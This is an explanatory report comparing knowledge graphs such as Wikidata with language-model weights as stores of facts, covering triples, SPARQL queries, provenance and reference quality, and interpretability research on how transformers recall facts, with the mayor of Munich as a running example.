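# Knowledge graphs and language model weights as stores of facts: transparency, traceability and citability

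## Two ways of storing a fact

People consult both knowledge graphs and large language models for facts. A knowledge graph is a database of statements about identified things, each linking a subject to a value or to another thing. A large language model is a program that generates text piece by piece, and any facts it can supply are stored implicitly in its weights, which are billions of numbers. Companies have used knowledge graphs for search, recommendations and fraud detection since Google introduced one under that name in 2012. People now ask chatbots built on language models many of the same questions.

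This section compares the two stores using the fact that Dominik Krause is the mayor of Munich. The City of Munich dates his term from 1 May 2026. His predecessor was Dieter Reiter. The fact is simple, public and recently changed, so it shows most of the differences between the two stores.

### The mayor of Munich in a knowledge graph

*Large Language Models, Knowledge Graphs and Search Engines* (Hogan, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Wikidata, a free knowledge graph that volunteers edit, contains about 100 million things and a billion facts. The unit of such a graph is the triple, a statement in the form subject, predicate, object, such as "Munich, head of government, Dominik Krause". The *RDF 1.2 Primer*, an introduction to the standard data format for these graphs from the web standards body W3C, prescribes that order for every statement. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract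 Data Model* defines asserting a triple as claiming that the relationship holds between the two things, though the claim may be false.

Names make poor subjects and objects, because many people and places share them. A graph therefore uses URIs, web-style identifiers that each name one thing and that anyone can use to refer to it. Wikidata's identifiers end in short codes: Q1726 for Munich, P6 for "head of government" and Q123754669 for Krause. With the codes in place of the words, the statement becomes

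Q1726 → P6 → Q123754669

which is unpleasant to read and hard to misunderstand. Other organisations use the same codes. The University of Cyprus Library's *Munich (Germany)* record carries Q1726 beside the city's numbers in other catalogues, and OpenSanctions' *Dominik Krause*, an entry in a database of sanctioned people and public officials, carries Q123754669. In Wikidata a statement can also have references and qualifiers, such as a source and a start date, as the glossary in Library Carpentry's *Reference* explains.

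To get the fact out, a user or a program writes a query in SPARQL, the standard query language for graphs made of triples:

`SELECT ?mayor WHERE { wd:Q1726 wdt:P6 ?mayor }`

The prefixes abbreviate the first part of Wikidata's addresses, and the question mark marks the unknown. The query engine finds the triples that have Munich as subject and "head of government" as predicate, then returns their objects. If the graph has no such triple, the result is empty. Longer queries chain several patterns. In an exercise on dates in the Wikidata Query Service tutorial, for instance, learners select sovereign states, then their heads of government, then those who are women, then the women's dates of birth.

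### The same fact in a language model

A language model has no third place to look in. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of these steps:

p(w₁, …, w_N) = ∏ p(w_t | w₁, …, w_{t−1})

The weights are the numbers in that computation, and they are set by training. The training program feeds the model a piece of text, compares the predicted next token with the one that follows, and shifts the weights slightly so that the actual token becomes more probable. It repeats this over trillions of tokens from web pages, books, news and Wikipedia. Developers then adjust the weights further with examples of good answers and with human preferences.

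If many of those texts mention Reiter as mayor of Munich, the trained model will tend to complete "The mayor of Munich is" with his name. The fact exists in the model only as this tendency. Nobody wrote a statement about Munich into the weights, the weights have no labels, and finding out which of them matter for this answer takes an experiment. Researchers call the facts that a model can state from its weights alone its parametric knowledge.

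Two projects have published what models produce about Munich from parametric knowledge. GPTKB's *Munich, Bavaria* lists 48 statements from a GPT model as triples. One gives the mayor as Dieter Reiter, with no source or date. The City of Munich's organisational chart of November 2024 lists Reiter as Lord Mayor and Krause as his first deputy. Krause has since become the first Green to hold the office, as Schultejans (2026) reported in *100 Tage Krause* for the news agency dpa, but nothing in the triple shows that it is out of date. LLMpedia's *Munich* is a much more detailed encyclopedia article, which the model DeepSeek V3.2 generated without any lookup. It covers the medieval quarrel over salt routes that led to the city's founding, the local mountain wind and the insurance industry. It names no mayor, only the SPD and CSU as the parties whose politicians long held the office.

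Out-of-date mayors turn up in other tests too. Krötzsch (2025), in *Knowledge Graphs*, a lecture course at TU Dresden, shows ChatGPT 4o's answer from November 2024 to a request for the ten largest cities with a female mayor. Only one of the ten, Tokyo, was right. The list included Berlin and Bogotá, although both had changed mayors. This was one question put to a model now two years old, so the score is a poor measure of current systems. The error is of the same kind as the one in Munich, a name that was right when people wrote the training texts.

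### Four properties that can come apart

People who prefer one store to the other often cite "transparency" in general. It helps to separate four narrower properties, because a store can have one and lack another.

A store is transparent if a person can read what it holds and see how it produced an answer. A statement is traceable if someone can follow it back to its source and through the steps that led to it. A statement is citable if it has a stable address and version that others can refer to and retrieve. A store is auditable if someone can list its contents, count them, draw a sample and check them systematically.

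The GPTKB page is a good test of these definitions because it looks like a knowledge graph but came from a language model. Anyone can read and count its statements on Munich, and the page has its own URI. But the page does not give the version of the model that produced "mayor: Dieter Reiter" or identify the texts that model was trained on. Writing a fact as a triple does not supply a source for it, so the statement is legible and has an address but is not traceable.

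The city's own organisational chart has a different weakness. It is easy to read and trace because it is in plain words and comes straight from the authority that knows, but its contents change. It had Reiter at the top in November 2024, and by July 2026 the City of Munich had put Krause there. Citing "the organisational chart of the City of Munich" without a date could support either name, because the citation doesn't identify the version.

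A newspaper report such as the one by Schultejans has a byline and a date, which make its claims traceable and citable. An archive of such reports is still hard to audit, because nobody can query it for every statement it contains about mayors. If a developer publishes a language model's weights, people can cite the model as a whole, because the exact file can have a version number and others can run the same prompt on it. They can't cite the fact about Munich separately, because it has no location of its own in the file.

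None of the four guarantees that a statement is true. OpenSanctions links to sources beside each field of its entry on Krause. A copy of that entry lists him as second mayor of the city from 2023, with no end date. Either OpenSanctions published that copy before the change of office or it missed the change. Traceability at least lets a reader follow the links to find out which.

### From rival to assistant

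The idea that a language model might do the job of a knowledge graph dates from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). ("Knowledge base" is the older and wider term for a store of structured facts, but here it means the same as "knowledge graph".) The paper points out that to fill a knowledge base from text, engineers need a chain of programs that spot names, decide what the names refer to and extract relations, and that errors accumulate from one program to the next. Engineers must also fix a schema, a list of permitted types and relations, in advance. A language model needs no schema or human labelling, and a user can ask it about any relation that language can express.

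Petroni and colleagues built a test called LAMA ("language model analysis") to measure how many facts such models had learned. They turned known facts into sentences with a gap, such as "Dante was born in ___", and had each model rank about 21,000 candidate words for the gap. By their definition, a model knows a fact if it fills the gap correctly. The largest part of the test used about 34,000 facts from Wikidata, across 41 relations. BERT-large, a Google model with 340 million weights, ranked the correct word first for 32.3 per cent of these facts, averaged over the relations. A knowledge base that a standard extraction program had built from text scored 33.8 per cent.

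That near-tie made the paper famous, but the extraction program had generous help. The researchers gave it sentences known to express the facts and let it match names perfectly; with ordinary string matching, it scored 6.1. However, a baseline that always picked the most common answer for each relation scored 22.0, so BERT beat informed guessing by only about ten points. BERT's scores also varied widely, from 74.5 on one-to-one relations such as "capital of" to 24.3 on relations where a subject can have several objects and an object several subjects. Petroni and colleagues warned that the model might have learned which words occur together without any real understanding. The experiment took its correct answers from Wikidata and compared the model with automatic extraction from text, not with a graph that people curate. Munich's mayor could not have been a test item, because LAMA allowed only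 single-token answers.

Two years later, Razniewski, Yates and colleagues (2021) replied in *Language Models As or For Knowledge Bases* that models cannot replace knowledge bases but can help people maintain them. Their comparison uses the terms "entity disambiguation", which means deciding which thing a name refers to, and "provenance", which is the record of where a statement came from, who or what added it, and when.

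| | Language model as knowledge base | Structured knowledge base |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | Learns from text without human labels | Manual or semi-automatic |
| Schema | Open-ended | Typically fixed |
| Adding facts | Difficult, with unpredictable side effects | Easy |
| Correcting or deleting facts | Difficult | Easy |
| Knows what it knows | No, assigns a probability to everything | Yes, a user can list the contents |
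| Entity disambiguation | None or limited | Common |
| Provenance | None | Common |

The model does better in the first two rows and worse in the rest. Razniewski and colleagues illustrated the rows with GPT-3, then one of the largest models, mostly using prompts about the computing pioneer Alan Turing. When prompted for the town where he died, GPT-3 produced "Warrington", but he died in Wilmslow. They guessed that the error came from reports of a memorial plaque at Warrington Crescent in London, but could not confirm this, so they could not know which text to correct. When prompted with "Alan Turing married", GPT-3 gave a woman's name with a probability of 21 per cent. Turing never married, and Wikidata records this explicitly by listing his spouse as "no value".

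The paper also acknowledged gaps in knowledge graphs. For the citizenship of the computer scientist Yann LeCun, Wikidata listed only France and omitted the United States, while GPT-3 gave France and, wrongly, Canada. Large graphs had no relation for "worked with", but GPT-3 correctly named several of Turing's colleagues. The paper proposed using models as a second opinion. Before an editor adds "Leonardo da Vinci, has won, Turing Award" to a graph, a program can check whether a model gives the claim any support, and flag it if not.

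The paper is a position paper, and its evidence is a set of anecdotes about model errors from 2021, which are a poor guide to the models of 2026. Its argument about provenance doesn't depend on those errors, because even if a model gave Wilmslow every time, its weights would still contain no reference for it. Researchers have since measured how hard it is to correct and trace facts stored in weights.

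Researchers dispute whether a model "knows" or "believes" facts at all. Petroni and colleagues defined what it means for a model to know a fact, while Razniewski and colleagues denied that GPT-3 had "tangible knowledge" of Turing's birthplace, to which it merely gave a probability of 83 per cent. Here, "parametric knowledge" means only that the model can produce the fact.

By 2025 the discussion had moved from which store is better overall to which questions each is better for. Hogan and colleagues, who include a founder of Wikidata and a writer of the 2021 reply, compared graphs, models and search engines on fifteen dimensions. They rated graphs well on transparency because a user can follow the steps of a query and, where someone recorded it, see the provenance of the data. They called language models black boxes. One can also prove that the graph queries "countries that are islands" and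 "islands that are countries" return the same list from any data, but nobody can prove this for a model by inspecting the two prompts. Language models rated higher on usability, since most people cannot write SPARQL, and on breadth, since even a billion facts are a tiny fraction of what the web contains as text.

They then sorted users' questions into four groups and fourteen kinds. The table summarizes their verdicts by group. The questions about Munich's mayor are illustrations added for this report.

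| Group and kinds | Example | Knowledge graph | Language model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts: popular, long-tail, dynamic, multi-hop, analytical | Which German cities of over 500,000 people have a Green mayor? | Precise; can join and count; patchy coverage | Good on popular facts; weak on rare, recent or computed ones |
| Explanations: commonsense, causal, exploratory | Why did Munich elect a Green mayor? | Related facts and browsing | Good coverage, in readable text |
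| Planning: instructive, recommendation, spatio-temporal | How do I petition the mayor? | Strong on places and times, poor on procedures | Interactive, but short of fresh local detail |
| Advice: lifestyle, cultural, philosophical | How should a guest address the mayor? | Little direct help | Combines many views, with possible cultural bias |

"Long-tail" questions are those that few people ask and few texts answer, and "multi-hop" questions require following several relations in a row. As a multi-hop test, Hogan and colleagues asked three models which winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, were born in Latin America. The right answer is Manuel Blum, who was born in Venezuela. The first model added a man who never won the award, the second added an Italian, and the third named nobody.

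These verdicts date from early 2025 and apply to models without search or other tools. Some of them don't apply to a model that can run a query or a calculation. Three of the four groups also lie largely outside what a graph can hold, so the case for graphs is limited to facts. Even for facts, the two stores overlap. "Who is the mayor of Munich?" is a popular question, the kind Hogan and colleagues expect both graphs and models to answer, unless the answer became known only after the model was trained. For one of their own examples, "Who is the mayor of Springfield?", either system may first have to ask which Springfield the user means, because there are so many.

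## How a knowledge graph records where a statement came from

A triple has no place for a source. The triple "Munich, head of government, Dominik Krause" has the same three identifiers whether an editor took it from the city's website or made it up. To make it traceable, a graph has to store further statements about it. According to *RQSS*, a study that scores the quality of Wikidata's references, Wikidata is the only open general-purpose graph that attaches sources to individual statements. DBpedia, another large open graph, supports sources only for whole items.

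### The parts of a Wikidata statement

Suppose an editor has read the report by Schultejans on Krause's first hundred days, which gives both his office and its starting date. The editor could enter the fact like this:

| Part | Entry | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Q1726 (Munich) | The thing the statement is about |
| Property | P6 (head of government) | The relation |
| Value | Q123754669 (Dominik Krause) | The other end of the relation |
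| Qualifier | P580 (start time): 1 May 2026 | Limits the statement or adds context |
| Rank | Preferred | Puts this value ahead of older ones |
| Reference | P854 (reference URL): the report's address; P813 (retrieved): the day the editor read it | The source |

A reference applies to the whole statement, including its qualifiers. The City of Munich's organisational chart of July 2026 lists Krause as Lord Mayor but gives no starting date. If an editor cited only the chart, the starting date "1 May 2026" would be unsupported, and nothing in the statement would show which part the source covers.

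To cite a publication rather than a web page, Wikidata's *Help:Sources*, a guideline for editors, recommends the property "stated in" (P248), which points to another Wikidata item, such as the item for a dictionary. *Suggesting Citations for Wikidata Claims based on Wikipedia's External References* (Curotto and Hogan, 2020) lists the statements that need no reference: common knowledge such as "Paris is a city", catalogue numbers that anyone can look up, and facts that the value itself confirms, as an album does for its performer. In principle, every other statement needs one. Wikidata describes itself as a secondary knowledge base, meaning that it records the population of Germany according to a particular source, for example, without claiming that the figure is true. It can therefore hold conflicting statements side by side, each supported by a different source.

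Rank decides which of several values a simple query returns. Editors usually keep the statements about former mayors and add end dates, so Munich's entry can list several heads of government. Teaching slides from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC) explain the rule for queries that use the short prefix `wdt:`, like the one in the previous section. If any value has preferred rank, the engine returns only preferred values. Otherwise it returns all values of normal rank. It never returns deprecated values, which editors have marked as wrong. The query for Munich's mayor therefore returns Krause alone only if someone has set the ranks properly. If every mayor has normal rank, it returns an undated list that includes Reiter. People or bots have to set the ranks, because the software does not derive them from the dates.

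Wikimedia's *MediaWiki Wikibase extension* documents two kinds of export that people can download, a full file with statements of every rank and a "truthy" file that leaves out deprecated statements. Users of the truthy file cannot see which values editors have rejected.

### A query that returns the source

The short form `wdt:P6` leads straight from Munich to Krause and bypasses the reference. To reach it, a query has to go through the statement node, a separate identifier that Wikidata gives to each statement:

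```
SELECT ?mayor ?start ?url ?read WHERE {
  wd:Q1726 p:P6 ?statement .
  ?statement ps:P6 ?mayor .
  OPTIONAL { ?statement pq:P580 ?start . }
  OPTIONAL {
    ?statement prov:wasDerivedFrom ?reference .
    ?reference pr:P854 ?url .
    OPTIONAL { ?reference pr:P813 ?read . }
  }
}
```

The prefix `p:` links Munich to the statement node. From there, `ps:` gives the value, `pq:` gives a qualifier, and `prov:wasDerivedFrom` links to the reference, which is also a node. The prefix `pr:` then gives the reference's contents. Because references are nodes, many statements can share one. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (Amaral, Piscopo and colleagues, 2021) shows a single reference to the Spanish Biographical Dictionary supporting both the birth and death dates of the painter Diego Velázquez.

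`OPTIONAL` keeps mayors in the results even when their statements lack a web reference. Without it, a careless reader might conclude that Munich had fewer mayors. The query also ignores rank, so it returns former mayors and any deprecated values. Adding `?statement wikibase:rank wikibase:PreferredRank` restricts it to preferred ones. The query finds only sources with a web address, and retrieving "stated in" references takes another line. A user has to know all this to get the provenance, which is much more than the one-line query required.

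People can cite a statement node's URI, but its format is less settled than that of an item's URI. *Document statement URI format for RDF*, a request in Wikimedia's task tracker, Phabricator, points out that the documentation doesn't guarantee a particular format, although programmers already rely on the pattern they see.

### General methods and what they cost

Wikidata's method is one of several forms of reification, which means treating a statement as a thing that other statements can describe. *Reifying RDF* (Hernández, Hogan and Krötzsch, 2015) compared four methods on a copy of Wikidata with about 57.1 million statements that could take qualifiers. In the table, X is the identifier of the statement about Krause.

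| Method | How it represents the statement | Rows for 57.1 million statements |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reification | X has subject Munich; X has predicate "head of government"; X has object Krause | 171.3 million |
| N-ary relation | Munich has the mayoralty X; X has the value Krause | 114.2 million |
| Singleton property | Munich, X, Krause; X is a special case of "head of government" | 114.2 million |
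| Named graph | Munich, "head of government", Krause, in graph X | 57.1 million, each with four parts |

These counts cover only the main claim. Start dates and sources attach to X and add the same number of triples whichever method the graph uses. Wikidata's format is a kind of n-ary relation, plus the direct triple for convenience.

All four methods give the statement its own identifier, which matters when the same triple describes more than one fact. Grover Cleveland, for example, served two non-consecutive terms as US president. The triple "Grover Cleveland, position held, President of the United States" is identical for both terms, but the dates, predecessors and successors differ. If those details were attached to the triple itself, nobody could tell which start date went with which end date.

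Named graphs seem to need the least extra data because they extend the triple with a fourth place, for the name of the graph it belongs to. They need even less when many statements share a source. If a bot imports statements about 10,000 mayors from one official register, it can put them all in one named graph and describe the register once. This is less precise, because the single record covers the whole batch and can't give one mayor a different source.

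None of these methods prescribes what to write about a source. For that, W3C published a vocabulary called PROV in 2013. It divides the history of a piece of data into entities (things such as a statement or a newspaper report), activities (such as an edit or an import) and agents (the people, organisations or programs responsible). A PROV record of the Munich statement might contain these triples:

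- statement X, was derived from, the report
- statement X, was generated by, the edit
- the edit, used, the report
- the edit, was associated with, the editor
- the report, was attributed to, Schultejans

That makes five provenance triples for one fact, not counting dates. Wikidata's statements use only the first of these relations, and the page's edit history records the editor's name and the time of the edit.

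A nanopublication packages a small claim so that others can cite it separately. It consists of four named graphs: one for the claim, one for where the claim came from, one for who published the package and when, and a short header that links the other three. The header takes four triples and each other graph takes at least one, so a one-triple claim needs at least seven. Publishers can compute the package's URI from its contents, which lets anyone who retrieves it check that nobody has changed it. The extra triples make sense for a finding about a gene that other researchers will cite, but they would be a heavy overhead for a billion routine facts.

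The newest method is part of RDF 1.2, the revision of the data format for graphs. It allows a whole triple to stand as the object of another triple:

```
:claim1 rdf:reifies <<( wd:Q1726 wdt:P6 wd:Q123754669 )>> .
:claim1 prov:wasDerivedFrom :report .
```

The first line introduces `claim1` as a name for the claim that Krause is head of government, and the second gives its source. Neither line asserts the claim, so to state it as a fact, the graph must also contain the plain triple. An asserted fact therefore needs one extra triple before its provenance is added, about the same as with a singleton property. Keeping the claim separate from the assertion lets the graph record claims that its owner doubts. For example, an editor could note that GPTKB lists Reiter as mayor without adding that to the graph as a fact. W3C's tutorial uses the claim that the moon is made of cheese as its example.

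Several claims can also share one triple while having different sources or dates. This deals with the Cleveland problem, which had led Hernández and colleagues to doubt a similar earlier proposal. W3C published RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation on 7 April 2026, and it still had that status in late August. W3C requires at least two independent implementations to pass every test before the formal semantics can advance. Some software already supports the new triples, including RDF4J, a programming toolkit for graphs, according to its *RDF 1.2 Triple Terms and SPARQL 1.2*.

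### When an answer comes from several triples

Many answers are not in the graph as single statements. Suppose a user asks which party the mayor of Munich belongs to. The query engine combines two triples:

1. Munich, head of government, Dominik Krause. Sources: Schultejans's report (R) or the city's organisational chart (C).
2. Dominik Krause, member of political party, the Greens. Source: the same report (R), which describes Krause as the first Green in the office.

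The answer needs both triples, but either source is enough for triple 1. If × joins sources that the answer needs together and + separates alternatives, its provenance is

(R + C) × R = (R × R) + (C × R)

There are two ways to support the answer. One uses the report for both triples, and the other uses the chart for triple 1 and the report for triple 2. Both use the report, so if the news agency withdrew it, the answer would lose its support even though the chart still named Krause. Counting the three references would not show that the answer depends on the report.

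A standard SPARQL query returns only "the Greens", without any of this information. In *Provenance Information in a Collaborative Knowledge Graph*, Piscopo, Kaffee and colleagues distinguish an "eager" approach, which records provenance when someone creates the data, from a "lazy" one, which computes it on request. Wikidata takes the eager approach, so it stores references for individual statements. When an answer combines two triples, the user must query the references of both.

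Programs can also infer new statements from a graph. In W3C's terms, a graph entails a statement if that statement is true in every situation in which the graph is true. Given a rule that heads of city governments are politicians, triple 1 entails that Krause is a politician. Nobody entered that statement, so it has no reference. Its provenance is triple 1 and the rule, and the rule may be wrong, for instance in a city under military administration. RDF lets each program decide whether to show entailed statements. If a program stores them alongside the entered ones, it should record how it derived them, or at least put them in a separate named graph.

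Counts are harder to trace to their sources. The answer to "How many large German cities have a Green mayor?" depends on every statement the engine counted and on any missing statements, which have no references to inspect.

### How often the trail leads to a source

Wikidata lets each statement carry references, but volunteers and bots have to add them. In July 2015 about half of its 65 million statements had a reference, according to Hernández and colleagues. By April 2020 the share was 77 per cent in a sample of 196 million statements that Amaral and colleagues drew from a fifth of all items. In August 2020 Curotto and Hogan reported that 68.6 per cent of 1.12 billion statements cited an external source, 6.0 per cent cited Wikipedia and 25.4 per cent cited nothing. *RQSS* later gave a figure of "more than 73%". Coverage rose quickly and then levelled off at around three quarters. Some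 of the unreferenced statements are exempt from needing a reference, so the share that lack a required one is less than a quarter.

The average is weak evidence about statements on mayors, though, because bots have imported enormous scientific collections, each with its reference attached. Amaral and colleagues found that more than 1.5 million statements shared one reference to an astronomical catalogue, and that almost 38 per cent of the web addresses in references led to a single biology site.

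Even when a statement has a reference, the link may be dead or the page may not support the statement. Piscopo and colleagues checked English-language web references from October 2016. They excluded two biology sites, which accounted for 1.45 million of the 1.63 million external references, filtered the rest further, and drew a sample of 2,586. Five paid online workers per question looked for the statement's subject, property and value on the page. Other workers classified the author and publisher, and the researchers used Wikidata's policy to decide which combinations counted as authoritative. They found that 61 per cent of the references were both relevant and authoritative.

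About half of the failures came from one link to a US census file, which 512 of the sampled references used. By the time of the study, the link redirected to a page without the data. Bots can attach the same source to hundreds of statements, which all lose their support if the source moves. The study covered a small part of the graph, because external web links then made up only 6 per cent of all references.

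Amaral and colleagues repeated the test four years later on a wider range of references. Their program found a web address for 99.5 per cent of 60,000 references, and 87 per cent of those addresses loaded. They then took 385 references with working addresses in each of six languages. Scripts checked pages with machine-readable data, and five workers judged each of the other pages. Of the 2,310 references, 91.7 per cent supported their statements and 67.0 per cent were authoritative. The authoritative share ranged from 94.8 per cent for Dutch, where museums and heritage institutions dominate, to about 43 per cent for Swedish, where many references lead to Wikimedia's own projects.

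Multiplying the shares for coverage, working links and support suggests that roughly six in ten Wikidata statements lead to a live page that supports them. The estimate is crude because one share counts statements while the others count references, and because the sample gave Japanese as much weight as English. It is still a fairer measure of how traceable knowledge graphs are than either the 77 per cent or the 91.7 per cent alone.

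The form of the reference made the largest difference. Direct web addresses supported the statement in 90 per cent of cases, while "stated in" references without an address or catalogue number did so in only 26 per cent. These "stated in" references may name only a whole database or book, which gave the workers little chance of finding the right entry. Some of the statements may therefore well have good support that a specialist could find.

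*RQSS* assesses references more broadly, using 34 automatic measures that include whether links work, whether they are secure and whether the reference data follows the expected format. Parts of Wikidata averaged 0.58 out of 1, with high scores for availability and low ones for completeness and verifiability. The average combines very different measures, so it does not mean that 58 per cent of references are good.

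Curotto and Hogan built a tool that could help editors find missing references by searching for supporting pages among the sources of the matching Wikipedia article. In a test on 163 references already in Wikidata, the known source was among the first three suggestions 72 per cent of the time, against 37 per cent for random picks. But those 163 were the only Wikidata references they found among the almost 38,000 web pages cited in the Wikipedia articles for 5,000 items, so we can learn little from the test about statements whose source is still missing. *Traceable LLM-based validation of statements in knowledge graphs* (2024) describes a method in which a language model checks a Wikidata statement against documents from a web search or from Wikipedia's references. A person can then read the same documents, which would not be possible if the model judged from its weights.

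### Circular sources and closed graphs

Some Wikidata statements cite Wikipedia, and these references can be circular. A single reference to the Cebuano-language Wikipedia was attached to more than 700,000 statements. Amaral and colleagues found that references to Wikipedia supported their statements 98 per cent of the time, more often than any other major kind. They are still poor sources under Wikidata's policy, because Wikipedia is a secondary work by volunteers. Many Wikipedia articles also fill their summary boxes with data from Wikidata. If a bot copies a mayor's name from a Wikipedia article into Wikidata, and another language's Wikipedia displays that name from Wikidata, the two articles will agree without providing independent evidence.

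Citations can also become circular when one knowledge graph draws on another. OpenSanctions' record for the office of Munich's second mayor, *Zweiter Bürgermeister, München*, gives the source dataset, the source identifier and the date on which the entry first appeared. The identifier is a Wikidata number, so anyone who cited OpenSanctions to confirm that Wikidata item would be citing Wikidata twice. Readers can at least detect the circularity, because the record identifies its source.

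Readers of a closed graph can't trace a statement to its source. Google's information panel for Christian Ude, the mayor of Munich from 1993 to 2014, credits the description at the top to Wikipedia but gives no source for the birthplace, spouse, previous offices and education below it. Google draws on Wikidata among other things, but it has not documented how it builds its graph or chooses between conflicting sources. It may keep excellent records internally, but outsiders cannot query the references behind a panel. Voice assistants have the same problem. Curotto and Hogan recount that Siri once told people the comics writer Stan Lee was dead, apparently because of a false statement in Wikidata. A Wikidata editor could check whether that statement had a reference, but someone who heard the answer from a phone could not.

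## How a language model stores and recalls a fact

A reader who doubts a Wikidata statement can look for a reference at its statement node, but a language model has no such node. To trace or correct a model's output about the mayor of Munich, someone first has to find the fact among billions of weights. Researchers have tried to do this since about 2020, mostly by interfering with a model partway through its computation and observing how its answer changes. They can now explain fairly well how recall works in general, but they still can't point to a set of weights and show that it holds only one given fact.

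### From the name to the answer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. LLaMA 3.1 8B, a Meta model with eight billion weights, has 32 of them. Each layer has two parts. Attention copies information from earlier tokens to later ones, and the feed-forward part works on one token at a time. Both add their results to the vector that is already there:

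new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

A token's vector therefore accumulates information as it passes through the layers. After the final layer, the last token's vector determines the next word. The vectors differ from prompt to prompt, but the weights stay fixed.

The standard account of recall owes most to Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. Applied to the prompt "The mayor of Munich is", it runs roughly like this:

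1. If "Munich" consists of several tokens, attention in the early layers gathers them at the last one.
2. Early feed-forward layers add attributes of Munich to that token's vector, including many that the prompt doesn't ask for, such as the state it lies in.
3. Attention carries the relation, "mayor of", to the last token of the prompt, "is".
4. In higher layers, attention uses the relation to pick the matching attribute out of Munich's vector and copies it to the last token, where it becomes the answer.

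The second step is the one that most resembles looking something up. Leaving out some constants, a feed-forward layer computes

output = Σᵢ φ(x · kᵢ) vᵢ

Here x is the incoming vector, each kᵢ is a "key" that x may match, and each vᵢ is a "value" that the layer adds in proportion to the match. The function φ suppresses poor matches. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020) pointed out that this is almost the formula for an older kind of artificial memory. The paper conjectured that each key responds to a pattern in the text and that its value favours the words that tend to follow it.

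Causal tracing gave the idea experimental support. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) ran a model three times on prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". In the first run they recorded every vector. In the second they added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less likely. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single vector from the first run. If "Seattle" became more likely again, that vector had carried information used to produce the answer.

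They did this for 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and 48 layers. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring one vector, at the last token of the name in layer 15, recovered 8.7 points. Around that location, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

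Geva and colleagues tested the later steps by blocking attention. When they stopped the last token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the answer fell by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the relation words reduced it by 35 to 45 per cent, and did so at lower layers, which suggests that information about the relation reaches the last token first. They also converted the name's vector into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. For "Iron Man" in GPT-2, the highest-scoring words included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark".

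Those models are small and old, but later studies have found the same general pattern. *Too Late to Recall* (2025) found the same two active sites in every language model it tested, one at the name in early layers and one at the last token in later layers. The details vary by model family. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025), blocking early feed-forward layers impaired recall most in GPT and LLaMA models, while in models based on Alibaba's Qwen, blocking early attention also impaired it substantially. A different test of attention in the same paper showed hardly any effect in the Qwen models, so some of the disagreement about where facts are stored comes from the method. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) describes recall as the sum of several mechanisms that contribute to the same answer. All such experiments require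 access to the weights, so outsiders can't repeat them on the closed models that most people use.

### Why it is not a lookup table

Each key-value pair in a language model must serve many facts, rather than holding one fact like a row in a table, because a rough count shows that a model can learn far more facts than it has pairs. A feed-forward layer typically has four times as many pairs as its vectors have numbers, according to *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A model with 32 layers and vectors of 4,000 numbers therefore has about half a million pairs. In *Can Language Models Act as Knowledge Bases at Scale?*, He, Wang and Wang (2024) trained the somewhat larger LLaMA-2-13b on 46 million Wikidata triples and got it to reproduce most of them. On a sample, its answers scored 81.6 out of 100 for word overlap with the right ones.

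It can do so because the meaningful units are directions in the vector space, and a model can use far more directions than it has neurons (which each respond to one key). Researchers call this superposition. *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features* (2026) compares each direction to a slider that the layers push up or down as a token passes through. Larger components serve many facts too. The survey *Knowledge Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) cites evidence that models reuse parts of the same circuit for the country a city is in, a person's birthplace and a country's language.

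One fact also needs many weights. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name before the model can answer. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", they let only some layers process Merkel's vector and fed the skipped layers vectors for Bill Gates. If the model still answered "German", it didn't need the skipped layers. They repeated this for 2,000 prompts each in LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. On average a fact needed about five layers in LLaMA and seven in Qwen, often with gaps between them.

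They also found a second sufficient set of layers for about 80 per cent of the facts, usually longer and higher up the stack. The search was greedy and could miss further sets, so there may be more redundancy. Nobody knows whether the models use these second sets when no one is interfering with them, and the sets might be leftovers from training.

This complicates any attempt to correct a fact. Meng and colleagues chose which weights to edit by first locating the fact. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether this helps, using 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with six billion weights. Causal tracing placed many of the facts outside the layers normally edited, but edits still succeeded almost completely at every layer tested except the last. The choice of layer explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for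 each fact raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Hochman and colleagues suggest that this may be because the name has to pass through several necessary stages, so an edit at any of them can change the answer, whether or not the fact is stored there. They did not test this explanation by editing, but it fits both sets of results. It would also mean that a successful edit is poor evidence of where the fact was stored.

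Unlike a table, a model often changes its answer when the same question is asked differently. In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 16 models on 4,411 factual and mathematical items, varying the wording, format, context and language. One model correctly placed the municipality of Acolman in Mexico, but placed it in Pakistan when the context changed. Shi and colleagues also measured how far the vector just before the answer shifted between versions of a question. In Qwen2.5-7B, items with stable vectors stayed correct under new versions 83.8 per cent of the time, compared with 66.3 per cent for items with unstable ones. Larger models were not reliably more stable. Between the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78.4 to 81.1 per cent, while the stability score fell from 0.545 to 0.480.

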